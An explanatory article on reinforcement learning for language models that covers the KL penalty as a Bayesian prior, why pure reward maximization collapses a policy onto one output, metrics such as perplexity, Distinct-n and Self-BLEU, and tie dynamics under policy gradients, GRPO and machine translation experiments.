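# What Happens to a Language Model Trained on Reward Without Its Pretrained Prior

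## What is the prior in reward training, and what does removing it mean?

Reward training uses reinforcement learning to adjust a language model so that its text scores higher on some numerical measure. Developers use it to make chat assistants helpful and inoffensive, and to make models better at mathematics and programming. It normally starts from a model that has learned to write by imitating a very large body of text, and its best-known form includes a penalty that grows as the model moves away from that starting point. In a Bayesian interpretation, the starting model is a prior, which describes what text looks like before anyone has judged which texts are good. Dropping the penalty removes this prior from the training objective, and models trained without the penalty have often repeated themselves or produced nonsense.

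### A language model as a distribution over texts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, a decomposition that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, use in their study of how generated text goes wrong:

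π(x) = π(x₁) · π(x₂ | x₁) · π(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 0.1 as the first token, "cat" 0.02 after "The", and "sat" 0.3 after "The cat". The three-token text then has probability 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0006. To generate text, the program draws a token, appends it and repeats. Although the model handles one token at a time, its token probabilities together define a probability distribution over all possible texts. If users supply prompts, the model defines one such distribution for each prompt, and the same reasoning applies to each.

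Pretraining sets these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters to make real documents, mostly from the internet, as probable as possible (Korbak, 2024, *Aligning language models with human preferences*). Those documents include insults, private details and falsehoods, and a model that imitates them well reproduces these too. Preventing this is one common reason for a second stage of training.

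### The two objectives

The second stage needs a reward r, which gives each text a number. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) distinguish verifiable tasks from non-verifiable ones. On verifiable tasks, a program can check the result, for instance by comparing the final answer to a math problem with the known answer. Non-verifiable tasks, such as creative writing, need a reward derived from human judgments or from another model. The reward can be very crude. In experiments for *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) scored a text 1 if it contained a chosen word and 0 if it did not.

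The model in training is called the policy, written π. The simplest objective is the average reward of the texts it produces:

J(π) = E[r(x)], with x drawn from π

This is pure reward maximization. A policy-gradient algorithm such as REINFORCE does this by sampling texts from the policy and raising the probability of each in proportion to its reward. The formula does not include the pretrained model π0, so two policies with the same average reward count as equally good, even if one produces ordinary English and the other strings of keywords.

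The second objective subtracts a penalty:

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖π0)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's own texts, of the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities:

KL(π‖π0) = E[log π(x) − log π0(x)], with x drawn from π

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. If a policy always produces the same text, and the pretrained model gives that text a probability of one in a million, the divergence is log 1 − log 0.000001, or about 13.8. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 1.38 units of reward, so this policy is better than an alternative only if its text earns enough extra reward to exceed the difference in their penalties.

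Nobody can compute the divergence exactly for real models, because there are too many possible texts. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) describe how training programs estimate it from samples. They write that the penalty is meant to limit drift away from natural language, over-optimization of an imperfect reward, and the forgetting of earlier abilities. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) calls π0 the "prior model" and says the penalty is meant to preserve fluency and diversity.

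### The conditioned distribution

The policy that maximizes the penalized objective is the following distribution, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof that no other policy does as well:

π*(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each text's probability under the pretrained model by a factor that rises with the text's reward, and the constant Z rescales the results so that they sum to one. An invented example with only three possible texts shows how strongly β affects these probabilities. In this example, a garbled text has a slightly higher reward than a fluent one, which can easily happen when the reward is a flawed classifier.

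| Text | Pretrained probability | Reward | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | Pure reward maximization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, off target | 90% | 0 | 54.9% | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Fluent, on target | 9.99% | 1.0 | 45.0% | 99.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Garbled, on target | 0.01% | 1.1 | 0.06% | 0.3% | 95.7% | 100% |

The pretrained model makes the fluent on-target text 999 times as probable as the garbled one. At β = 0.1, the garbled text's extra tenth of a point multiplies its relative weight by only 2.7, so the fluent text remains far more probable. At β = 0.01, the same difference multiplies it by about 22,000, which outweighs the prior. A penalty with a small enough coefficient therefore offers little protection, and whether a training run "has a prior" is partly a matter of degree.

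The name "prior" comes from the Bayesian reading of this formula that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) gave in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Bayes' rule updates a prior probability by multiplying it by the likelihood of the evidence and rescaling. In the conditioned distribution, π0(x) is the prior and exp(r(x)/β) acts as the likelihood. To make the match exact, they introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether a text x meets the standard expressed by the reward, and define the probability of "yes" as exp(r(x)). This is a valid probability as long as rewards are never above zero. If r(x) is the log of the probability that x is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the conditioned distribution is the pretrained model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. If rewards can exceed zero but have an upper bound, subtracting that bound from every reward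 meets the requirement and changes only Z.

This reading is easiest to see with an absolute rule. Let b(x) be 1 if a text contains no swear word and 0 if it contains one. The target π0(x)·b(x)/Z gives texts with swear words zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of all the others. It can be sampled by running the pretrained model and discarding outputs that break the rule. Khalifa and colleagues had derived the same target differently, by finding the distribution closest in divergence to the pretrained model among all those that satisfy a constraint.

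The algebra holds however one interprets it, but the Bayesian reading also explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. On this view, training aims for an updated version of the pretrained distribution, and the penalty makes that distribution the target. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the account is incomplete. It gives little guidance on choosing β, and it does not explain why average reward in experiments with human feedback rises roughly in line with the square root of the divergence. A trained network also only approximates the conditioned distribution, so a bad result can come from a bad target or from a poor approximation to a good one.

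### Three ways to remove the prior

The most direct way to remove the prior is to set β to zero. Mittal and colleagues describe this as pure reward maximization and say it is common on verifiable tasks, but warn that it encourages the policy to put all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Training can also lack an effective pull toward the pretrained model when β is positive. Shah and colleagues show that this happens if programmers put the simplest estimate of the divergence directly in the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) instead of subtracting it from the reward, because the estimate's contribution to the gradient then averages out to zero. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B this way, training became unstable at two of the settings they tried, β = 0.1 and β = 1.

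A developer can also use a regularizer that does not involve the pretrained model, usually an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. This amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform distribution in place of π0. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a uniform reference encourages randomness, while a pretrained reference keeps the policy close to the pretrained model. With a uniform reference, the factor π0(x) in the formula for the conditioned distribution becomes a constant and drops out. A uniform distribution gives a sentence and a random string of the same length equal probability, so it contains no information about language.

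The third possibility is to train on reward from random weights, with no pretraining. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) included one model of roughly this kind, GSGAN, in *Texygen*, a benchmark of early text generators. GSGAN learned from a second network's attempts to tell its output from real text, and it was the only model in the benchmark with no pretraining. It produced no meaningful sentences, and the researchers left it out of the comparison on real text. Since GSGAN also used a different training technique from most of the others, we can't attribute its failure to the missing pretraining alone.

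Removing the prior means removing it from the training objective. Training from random weights is a separate problem and is not considered here. With β at zero, or with an entropy bonus, training still begins from the pretrained weights, so the policy's first samples are ordinary text. It is an open question whether this starting point is enough to keep the text ordinary as training goes on. The model in the penalty is often the raw pretrained model, but some developers use one that has already learned to follow instructions, so "pretrained model" here means whichever model reward training started from.

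### How researchers measure the damage

Perplexity is the usual automatic measure of fluency. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 12 means that the scoring model's average uncertainty per token equals that of a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. The scoring model should be the pretrained model or a third model, because a collapsed policy assigns high probability to its own output, whatever that output is. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), for example, scores one model's text with a base model from a different family.

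Damaged text can have a perplexity far above or far below that of normal text, so low perplexity is not a reliable sign of quality. Holtzman and colleagues measured several kinds of text with GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model from 2019. Human writing had a perplexity of 12.38. Text made by always picking the most probable next token had a perplexity of 1.50, and about 74% of those passages got stuck in a repeating loop. Text sampled directly from the model's probabilities had a perplexity of 22.73 and was often incoherent.

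Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability across outcomes. A policy that chooses evenly among eight texts has an entropy of 3 bits, and one that always writes the same text has an entropy of zero. The value depends on what counts as an outcome. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports entropy over final answers, calculated by sampling 256 responses to each mathematics question and grouping those with the same answer. This entropy fell after reward training at every level of difficulty, but it does not capture differences in reasoning between responses that reach the same answer.

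Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams, or runs of n tokens, divided by the total number of n-grams in the output. The phrase "high quality high quality" has four words but only two different ones, so its Distinct-1 is 0.5. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) introduced the measure to detect chatbots that kept answering "I don't know". Its version was slightly different and divided by the total number of words. Khalifa and colleagues later used Distinct-n to detect repetition within a single text, while *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) pools the n-grams of many responses.

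Zhu and colleagues proposed Self-BLEU to measure overlap between samples. BLEU is a machine translation score based on the n-grams a sentence shares with reference sentences. Self-BLEU averages the BLEU scores of each generated sentence against the rest of the batch. A batch of identical sentences scores 1 and a batch with nothing in common scores close to 0, so a higher score means less diversity. The simplest check is to draw many samples and count exact duplicates. In one experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, a policy produced the same sentence in all 10,000 samples.

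That sentence was good English, so fluency and diversity need separate measures. The reward for the policy that produced it included the pretrained model's own probability for each text, and the policy lost all its diversity but stayed fluent. Another policy in the same study, trained on the reward without that term, produced broken strings such as "performance performance performance". Each of the samples shown occurred only once in the 10,000, so counting duplicates would have missed the repetition. Self-BLEU detected it because the strings were made of the same few words. Text can also be diverse without being fluent. The text that Holtzman and colleagues sampled directly from GPT-2 had a Self-BLEU of 0.28, slightly more varied than human writing at 0.31, but was the hardest of all to understand.

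Models trained to reason show a milder version of the first pattern. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that their responses had perplexities in the lower part of the base model's range, meaning the base model was already likely to write them. The trained models could also solve a narrower range of problems. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) tracked one 7-billion-parameter model through training and found that its responses steadily became less varied in wording, logic and meaning.

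Different measures of diversity can disagree, so a report that diversity survived or collapsed means little unless we know which measure the researchers used. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) compares texts from successive generations of models trained on their own output, a process that differs from reward training but has similar symptoms. In one setting, the measure based on the number of different items fell by 0.81 bits, while a measure that gives more weight to frequent items rose by 0.94 bits. Distinct-n and Self-BLEU barely changed on the same texts, although perplexity had become 3.8 times worse.

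## Why does maximizing reward alone favour a single output?

Expected reward is an average over the texts a policy produces, so a policy trained on reward alone scores highest by always producing the text with the highest reward. This holds whenever one text has a higher reward than all the others, whether or not the reward is accurate.

### The corner argument

Expected reward is a weighted average. Each text contributes its reward, multiplied by the probability that the policy produces it:

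J(π) = π(x₁) · r(x₁) + π(x₂) · r(x₂) + π(x₃) · r(x₃) + …

A policy's score is the average reward of the texts it writes, so it can't exceed r(x*), where x* is the text with the highest reward. A policy that always writes x* scores r(x*), and a policy that sometimes writes anything else scores less. Korbak and colleagues call this optimum a degenerate, deterministic generative model.

The same argument has a geometric form. With three possible texts, every policy is a point in a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always writes the same text, and the other points are mixtures. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so plotting it as a height above the triangle gives a flat, tilted sheet, which is highest at a corner. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) uses this reasoning to prove that a sequential decision problem has an optimal policy without randomness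 if the agent can observe the full state. An agent that can't tell some states apart may do better by randomizing. This doesn't apply here because a language model's input includes the whole prompt and everything it has written so far.

Linearity also means that concentrating probability never brings diminishing returns. Moving one percentage point of probability from a text with reward 0.8 to one with reward 0.9 raises expected reward by 0.001, whether the better text already has 1% of the probability or 98%. By contrast, the rate of change of a KL penalty with respect to π(x) is β · (log(π(x)/π0(x)) + 1), which falls toward minus infinity as π(x) approaches zero. If a policy gives zero probability to a text that the pretrained model could write, moving a tiny amount of probability back to that text lowers the penalty by more than it lowers expected reward. The penalized optimum therefore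 gives every such text some probability, though perhaps very little.

A real policy trained without the penalty doesn't put all its probability on one output either, because standard language models give every token a probability above zero. But it can get very close. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a model that writes one token at a time can easily concentrate on a single text. It only has to learn one highly probable token for each position.

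When a model is trained on many prompts, the optimum has one fixed text per prompt. This is because expected reward is an average over prompts, and a flexible enough network can change its answer to one prompt without changing the others. A reply in the comments on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, the forum version of Korbak and colleagues' paper, extends this to models that hold conversations or query search engines. It argues that each situation has its own distribution over outputs, and that each distribution is likely to collapse. Such a model can still look varied because different prompts may produce different texts, so the collapse is visible only in repeated samples from the same prompt.

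The argument requires that a best text exists. Suppose each added exclamation mark raised the reward toward 1 without ever reaching it. Every text would then have a better one, and Dymetman notes that such a reward has no optimal policy. A limit on length guarantees a best text, because it leaves only finitely many texts.

### An example with four texts

Suppose a classifier rewards positive sentiment and only four texts are possible. The numbers are invented, and the columns match those in the earlier three-text example.

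| Text | Pretrained probability | Reward | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | Pure reward maximization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "We had a lovely evening" | 30% | 0.8 | 44.9% | 35.5% | 0% | 0% |
| B: "The soup was great" | 20% | 0.9 | 36.6% | 64.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| C: "The bus was late" | 49.99% | 0.1 | 18.5% | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| D: "great great great great" | 0.01% | 1.0 | 0.02% | 0.09% | 91.7% | 100% |

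The pretrained model has an expected reward of 0.47. Always writing B would raise this to 0.9, and always writing D would raise it to 1.0, so maximizing reward alone gives D all the probability. The result doesn't depend on the pretrained probabilities, so D would still get all the probability even if the pretrained model gave it a probability of one in a trillion.

Under the penalized objective, a text with a higher reward and a lower pretrained probability overtakes a rival when β falls below this value:

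β = (difference in reward) / log(ratio of pretrained probabilities)

D's reward is 0.1 higher than B's, and B is 2,000 times as probable under the pretrained model. The crossover is therefore at 0.1 / log 2,000, or about 0.013. If D's pretrained probability were one in a trillion, the crossover would be at about 0.004.

At β = 0.01, the conditioned distribution already puts nearly all its probability on one text. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that weak penalties often lead to target distributions with a single peak. How many texts keep substantial probability depends on how large the reward differences are relative to β and how unequal the pretrained probabilities are.

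### Ties and the vanishing penalty

Many rewards give their highest score to more than one text. A program that checks the final answer to a math problem gives 1 to every correct solution, however it is worded. The word detector that Khalifa and colleagues used as a reward gives 1 to infinitely many sentences. In these cases, any policy that writes only top-scoring texts is optimal, however often it writes each one.

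We can see this by replacing the classifier in the example with a yes-or-no test for the words "lovely" and "great". A, B and D pass and get a reward of 1, while C fails and gets 0. Always writing A is now optimal, but so is always writing D or any mixture of A, B and D. These policies all have the same expected reward, so which one a training run ends with depends on how training proceeds.

Adding even a very small KL penalty breaks the tie. The conditioned distribution multiplies the pretrained probability of each tied text by the same factor, so tied texts keep their original proportions at every β above zero. In the example, A remains one and a half times as probable as B. As β shrinks, C's share goes to zero, and the distribution approaches the pretrained distribution restricted to texts that pass the test, which is about 60% A, 40% B and 0.02% D. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski,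 Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proves that the conditioned distribution has this limit for yes-or-no rewards. Dymetman gives the corresponding result for any bounded reward that reaches its maximum on some text.

The conditioned distribution approaches this limit quickly. If the pretrained model passes the test with probability p, the share of probability left on failing texts is

(1 − p) / (1 − p + p · exp(1/β))

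In the example, p is about one half, so the share of failing outputs is 12% at β = 0.5 and about 0.005% at β = 0.1. A weaker pretrained model needs a smaller β to reach the same pass rate. Dymetman calculates that a 90% pass rate requires a β of about 0.45 if the pretrained model passes half the time, and 0.23 if it passes one time in ten.

Shrinking the penalty toward zero therefore gives a different result from removing it. The restricted distribution and a policy that always writes D both have an expected reward of 1, but their divergences from the pretrained model are about 0.7 and 9.2, respectively. The restricted distribution therefore scores about 8.5β higher on the penalized objective, which is 0.85 at β = 0.1 and 0.0085 at β = 0.001. It scores higher for every positive β, but at β = 0 the two policies score the same. Kruszewski and colleagues write that training is then plain REINFORCE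 and "no safeguard remains to preserve diversity."

But Dymetman argues that if a network can't represent the restricted distribution, lowering β tends to push it toward one or a few texts that pass.

### Why a reward on single texts can't ask for variety

When several texts tie for the highest reward, a policy that varies among them is one of many optimal policies. No fixed reward on single texts can make it the only one, because a policy that flips a coin to decide which of two others to follow has an expected reward halfway between theirs and so can never beat the better one.

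This limitation matters when the goal concerns proportions. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a developer who wants half of all generated texts to mention women. A reward can encourage or discourage such mentions in each text, but it can't make the 50% share the unique optimum. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that no fixed reward can express some goals that depend on how often an agent visits each state. One example is pure exploration, where the agent should spread its visits widely. The paper's solution is a game in which a second player keeps changing the reward as the policy changes.

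The KL penalty also amounts to a changing reward. Korbak and colleagues rewrite the penalized objective as ordinary expected reward, with the following reward for each text:

r(x) + β · (log π0(x) − log π(x))

The last term lowers the reward of a text as the policy makes it more probable. If we remove that term and keep log π0(x), the reward no longer depends on the policy and the corner argument applies again, although the text with the highest reward is now more likely to be fluent.

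Another approach is to score several outputs together. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes such an objective with several possible reward functions, each of which accepts a different output. Suppose two readers each like only one text, the texts differ, and either reader is equally likely to turn up. If the policy writes one text, it succeeds 50% of the time however it divides its probability between the two. If it writes two texts and only the better one counts, it still succeeds 50% of the time if it always repeats itself, but 75% of the time if it divides its probability evenly. The paper proves that, with two or more attempts, the even split is the unique optimum for any number of such reward functions. The objective is no longer linear in the probabilities, so its maximum doesn't have to be at a corner.

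### Collapse, poor exploration and reward error

Korbak and colleagues argue that distribution collapse is distinct from two other problems in reinforcement learning, though they accept that both can make it worse. One is poor exploration, where training never samples the best outputs and converges on worse ones. The other is a reward that doesn't match what the developers want. Even if training sampled all texts uniformly, the optimal policy would still give all its probability to x*. And even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, they write, "we still would not want the LM to generate only x*."

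In the four-text example, the policy collapses onto one text whether or not training explores all four. We found the optimum by comparing the rewards of all four texts, and D received all the probability. Poor exploration would have produced better text. A batch of 1,000 samples from the pretrained model has about a 90% chance of not including D, and a training run that never sampled D would have collapsed onto a fluent text, most likely B, which has the highest reward of the other three.

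Sinha, Elango and Liu reach the same conclusion in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* and argue that remedies based on exploration only delay the collapse. They also describe collapse as independent of entropy regularization. That is correct for the expected-reward term alone, but adding an entropy bonus or a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient changes the objective, and the new optimum doesn't put all the probability on one output.

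Unstable training may also cause bad output. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) repeat Korbak and colleagues' argument and report that they saw collapse in their own experiments with 7-billion-parameter models. When they varied the training settings, 37% of their runs of reinforcement learning from human feedback ended with exploding loss. Such a run has failed to optimize its objective, so its bad output isn't evidence about the optimum.

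D's high score is plainly a mistake by the classifier, so the bad result could come from that mistake or from the objective. To separate the two, suppose the classifier recognizes D as garbled and gives it a reward of 0. B now has the highest reward, and pure maximization gives it all the probability. Every output is fluent English, but "We had a lovely evening" never appears, although its reward is only 0.1 lower. Entropy falls from about 1.5 bits in the pretrained model to zero. The conditioned distribution at β = 0.1 would produce B about 64% of the time and A about 36%, with an entropy of about 0.9 bits.

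Correcting the reward has restored fluency but not diversity. Korbak and colleagues list lower fluency and lower diversity together as symptoms of collapse, but the example fully supports their distinction only for diversity. At the optimum, fluency suffers only if a garbled text has or ties for the highest reward, which means the reward doesn't penalize something its designers wanted to avoid. The KL penalty can help with both problems. With the original, mistaken reward, a β of 0.1 kept the probability of D at 0.09% and left substantial probability on both A and B.

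A commenter on the forum version draws a similar distinction, arguing that collapse onto a bad output is clearly harmful and can also stall learning by making exploration less likely, but that collapse onto the best output may be exactly what a developer wants.

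## How does training collapse when many outputs are equally good?

Pure reward maximization doesn't determine how a model divides probability among equally good outputs, so the split depends on the training algorithm. The usual policy gradient widens any difference in their probabilities, and random sampling creates differences even when the probabilities start equal.

### The likelier output pulls ahead

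A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Most analyses of collapse simplify this by giving each complete output its own logit, as if the model chose a whole text in one step.

The exact policy gradient averages over every possible output instead of a sample. It changes the logit of output i at this rate:

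p_i · (r_i − V)

Here p_i is the output's probability, r_i is its reward, and V is the policy's average reward, so r_i − V is the output's advantage. The gradient includes the factor p_i because it weights each output by how often the policy produces it.

Suppose there are only three possible outputs, and two of them are correct. The average reward is then 0.5.

| Output | Probability | Reward | Logit change, policy gradient | Logit change, natural gradient |
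|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| B (correct) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| C (wrong) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

If two outputs, A and B, have the same reward but A is 1.5 times as probable, the policy gradient raises A's logit 1.5 times as fast. This increases A's lead over B, which makes the difference in speed even larger at the next update.

A's lead over B keeps growing as long as C has any probability. If z_A and z_B are the logits of A and B, then with these rewards exp(−z_A) − exp(−z_B) stays constant during training, so we can calculate the later probabilities exactly. When C falls to 10%, A has 62% and B has 28%. At 1%, A has 82% and B has 17%. At 0.1%, A has 93% and B has 7%, and A's probability approaches 100% as C's approaches zero.

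The process slows as training succeeds, because the advantage of a correct output equals C's remaining probability. Reducing that probability from 1% to 0.1% takes more than seven times as long as reducing it from 50% to 1%. A run that stops early can therefore keep much of B's probability.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives the same dynamics and concludes that collapse is inevitable even among outcomes with equal rewards. The proof assumes that reward arrives only at the end, that each outcome has its own logit, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. The paper also describes the leading outcome's edge over its rivals as growing exponentially. Exponential growth would require the advantage term in the formula to stay constant, but among tied best outputs that term shrinks toward zero. In the example, B's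 share eventually falls only in proportion to one over the square root of training time.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that collapse doesn't depend on the optimization algorithm. The natural gradient is a counterexample when outputs tie. It measures the size of a step by the change in the policy's distribution rather than in its parameters. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) implies that each logit then moves in proportion to its advantage, without the factor p_i. The logits of A and B rise at the same speed, so their probabilities keep the same ratio while C disappears, which leaves 60% on A and 40% on B. If the pretrained model supplied the starting probabilities, a vanishing KL penalty would give the same restricted distribution.

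Training with the natural gradient still collapses when rewards differ. If two outputs have rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, the log of the ratio of their probabilities grows at a steady 0.1 per unit of time, however small the worse one's initial disadvantage. But the natural gradient does preserve outputs that are exactly as good as the winner. The ordinary gradient eliminates them, which the expected-reward objective allows.

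### Sampling turns luck into a lead

Real training can't average over all outputs, so REINFORCE works from a few samples, which adds noise to the exact gradient.

Suppose two texts both earn a reward of 1 and start at 50% each, with a learning rate of 0.5. If the policy samples the first text, the update raises that text's probability to 62%. Sampling it again would raise it to 71%, while sampling the other would lower it to 47%. The first text is now more likely to be sampled, but its update is smaller. These effects cancel, so the expected change in both logits is zero and the updates don't tend to restore the even split. Updates also become smaller on average as one text approaches certainty, so over a long run one text or the other dominates most of the time.

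Subtracting a baseline from the reward removes this effect when all outputs have the same reward, but not when the tied outputs are better than others. With a baseline of 1, every sample in the two-text example has a net reward of zero, so the policy doesn't change. In the three-output example, the natural baseline is the average reward, 0.5. Samples of A and B then each have a net reward of 0.5, so training still reinforces whichever correct output the policy samples. The net reward of a correct output approaches zero only when the policy almost always succeeds. The baseline also has no effect on the exact gradient, since subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change r_i − V.

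Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method common in reasoning RL, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average reinforces each correct response less as correct responses become more common, but dividing by the standard deviation weakens this effect. If seven of eight responses are correct, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, each correct one is 0.125 above the average, and the division raises this to about 0.38.

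Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) analyze ties under GRPO in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. They assume a finite set of outputs, each with its own logit and representing a group of solutions that share a strategy, and they set the KL coefficient to zero. For two correct outputs, they find that the expected change in the log of their probability ratio is proportional to the difference between their probabilities. The exact gradient has the same feedback. If the probabilities are equal, the expected change is zero, but a batch of samples rarely contains equal numbers of each output. With three equally likely correct outputs, equal counts are impossible in eight samples and occur only about 8.5% of the time in nine.

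The researchers tested this with a small softmax policy that had three correct outputs and whose probabilities they could observe exactly. GRPO concentrated the probability on the correct output that was initially most likely when the starting probabilities were uneven, and collapsed onto an arbitrary correct output when they were equal.

Training with many equally good outputs has been compared to a Pólya urn, in which one draws a ball, returns it and adds another of the same colour. Early luck has a lasting effect in both. In the standard urn, however, the colours settle at random proportions and usually all survive, so the comparison explains the persistence of early leads better than it explains complete collapse. The additional pressure towards collapse comes from the exact gradient, which favours the more likely output.

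Rare correct outputs may also never be sampled. With eight samples per prompt, an output with a probability of 0.1% appears in about one batch in 125, and training may revisit a prompt only a few times. Lochab and colleagues argue that an output loses probability whenever the policy fails to sample it, because the others gain. In the three-output example, however, a very rare fourth output would at first gain slightly as C lost probability. It would still fall behind A and B, and it would start to lose probability once C was nearly gone.

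### The machine translation experiments

Choshen, Fox and colleagues documented this drift in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), years before reasoning RL became common. They asked whether reinforcement learning improved translation systems by teaching them better translations or merely by making them more certain, and they called the growth in certainty the peakiness effect. Their analysis assumes exactly one correct token at each position, because developers usually train translation systems against a single reference translation.

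Their first test gave every token the same reward of 1. They took 10,000 next-token distributions over a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens from a pretrained translation model and applied one REINFORCE step to each. The exact gradient of a constant reward is zero, but average entropy still fell from 2.9 to 2.85, and far more of the updates raised the probability of the most likely token than lowered it. This happened because REINFORCE raised the probability of whichever token was sampled, and likely tokens were sampled more often.

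The second test simulated a decent but imperfect translation model. The correct token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were initially most probable earned 1, and all others earned 0. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 within 100,000 steps, so the policy became almost deterministic. Yet in that time REINFORCE failed to make the correct token the most probable one unless that token had started in second place. The policy could thus put nearly all its probability on one of ten equally rewarded tokens, even though a rarely sampled token earned twice as much.

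They then trained a full German-to-English translation system, using BLEU as the reward. Unlike the simulation, a full system rarely samples from the same context more than a few times, and an update for one context can affect others. The average entropy of its next-token distributions fell from 3.45 to 2.82, a much smaller decline than in the simulation. Its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73, and to 30.72 when they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1. They concluded that some of the reported benefit of reinforcement learning in translation might come from peakiness and not from the reward. Subtracting a constant baseline, so that the expected reward was zero, stopped the system from learning, which they took as further evidence.

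Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, dispute this conclusion. They distinguished between training a system further on the kind of text it already knew and adapting it to a new kind. On familiar text, even informative rewards produced small gains, at most about half a BLEU point, and they suggest that this is why a constant reward had looked just as good. A new kind of text gave the system more to learn:

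| Training on a new kind of text | Rise in average probability of the most likely token | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained system) | – | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 115% | 20.35 |
| BLEU as reward | 89% | 22.62 |
| BLEU as reward, minus its running average | 95% | 24.53 |

The constant reward made the system much more certain of its translations without improving them. Lowering the learning rate tenfold limited the damage, and BLEU rose by only about 0.1. A related method that compares five sampled translations at a time reached 27.08 BLEU with an informative reward, so the content of the reward mattered.

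These results refute the idea that peakiness explains the gains in general, but every policy-gradient variant Kiegeland and Kreutzer tested did increase peakiness. Subtracting a running average from an informative reward increased it slightly more. That fits the argument that a baseline doesn't stop policies from concentrating when some outputs are better than others, although faster learning could also explain this. On familiar text, a constant reward raised the average probability of the most likely token by only 1%, so drift from noise alone can be very small in a real system.

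### Why entropy falls in reasoning RL

More recent theories try to predict how the entropy of a language model changes during training. Cui and colleagues show that the change after one policy-gradient step is approximately

−η · Cov(log p_i, p_i · A_i)

where η is the learning rate, A_i is the advantage of output i and the covariance is over the policy's own samples. Entropy tends to fall when the outputs that the policy already prefers are also better than average, and it can rise when training rewards a rare output. The derivation assumes that every output in every context has its own logit and that steps are small enough to ignore all but their first-order effect.

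The researchers trained 11 base models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, they treated each complete response as one action. The covariance closely followed the decline in entropy and stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling. They also found that performance fit the curve b − a · exp(entropy), with a and b fitted for each model and dataset. The curve implies a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. They caution that the pattern may not be universal, since others who used different models or data not generated by the policy saw entropy behave differently.

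*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler rule for a single token. Raising a token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above exp(−H), where H is the current entropy in natural-log units, and raises entropy if the probability is below exp(−H). Lowering the logit has the opposite effect. The analysis also assumes small steps, no KL penalty and no entropy bonus.

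In the three-output example, entropy doesn't measure the competition between equally good outputs. The initial entropy is about 1.03, so the rule's threshold is 0.36. A and B start below this probability, and the wrong output C starts above it. The first steps of training therefore increase entropy, even as A pulls ahead of B. Later, entropy falls partly because C disappears, as intended, and partly because B does, so we can't separate the two effects by looking at a falling entropy curve.

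A full GRPO step changes all the logits at once, so Wang and colleagues extend the rule. They give each token the score p · (H + log p) and compare the sampled token's score with the average score over the distribution. Rewarding a token lowers entropy if its score is above this average. When the policy generates its own training samples, the expected difference from the average is zero, so if every sample had the same positive advantage, expected entropy would not change to first order.

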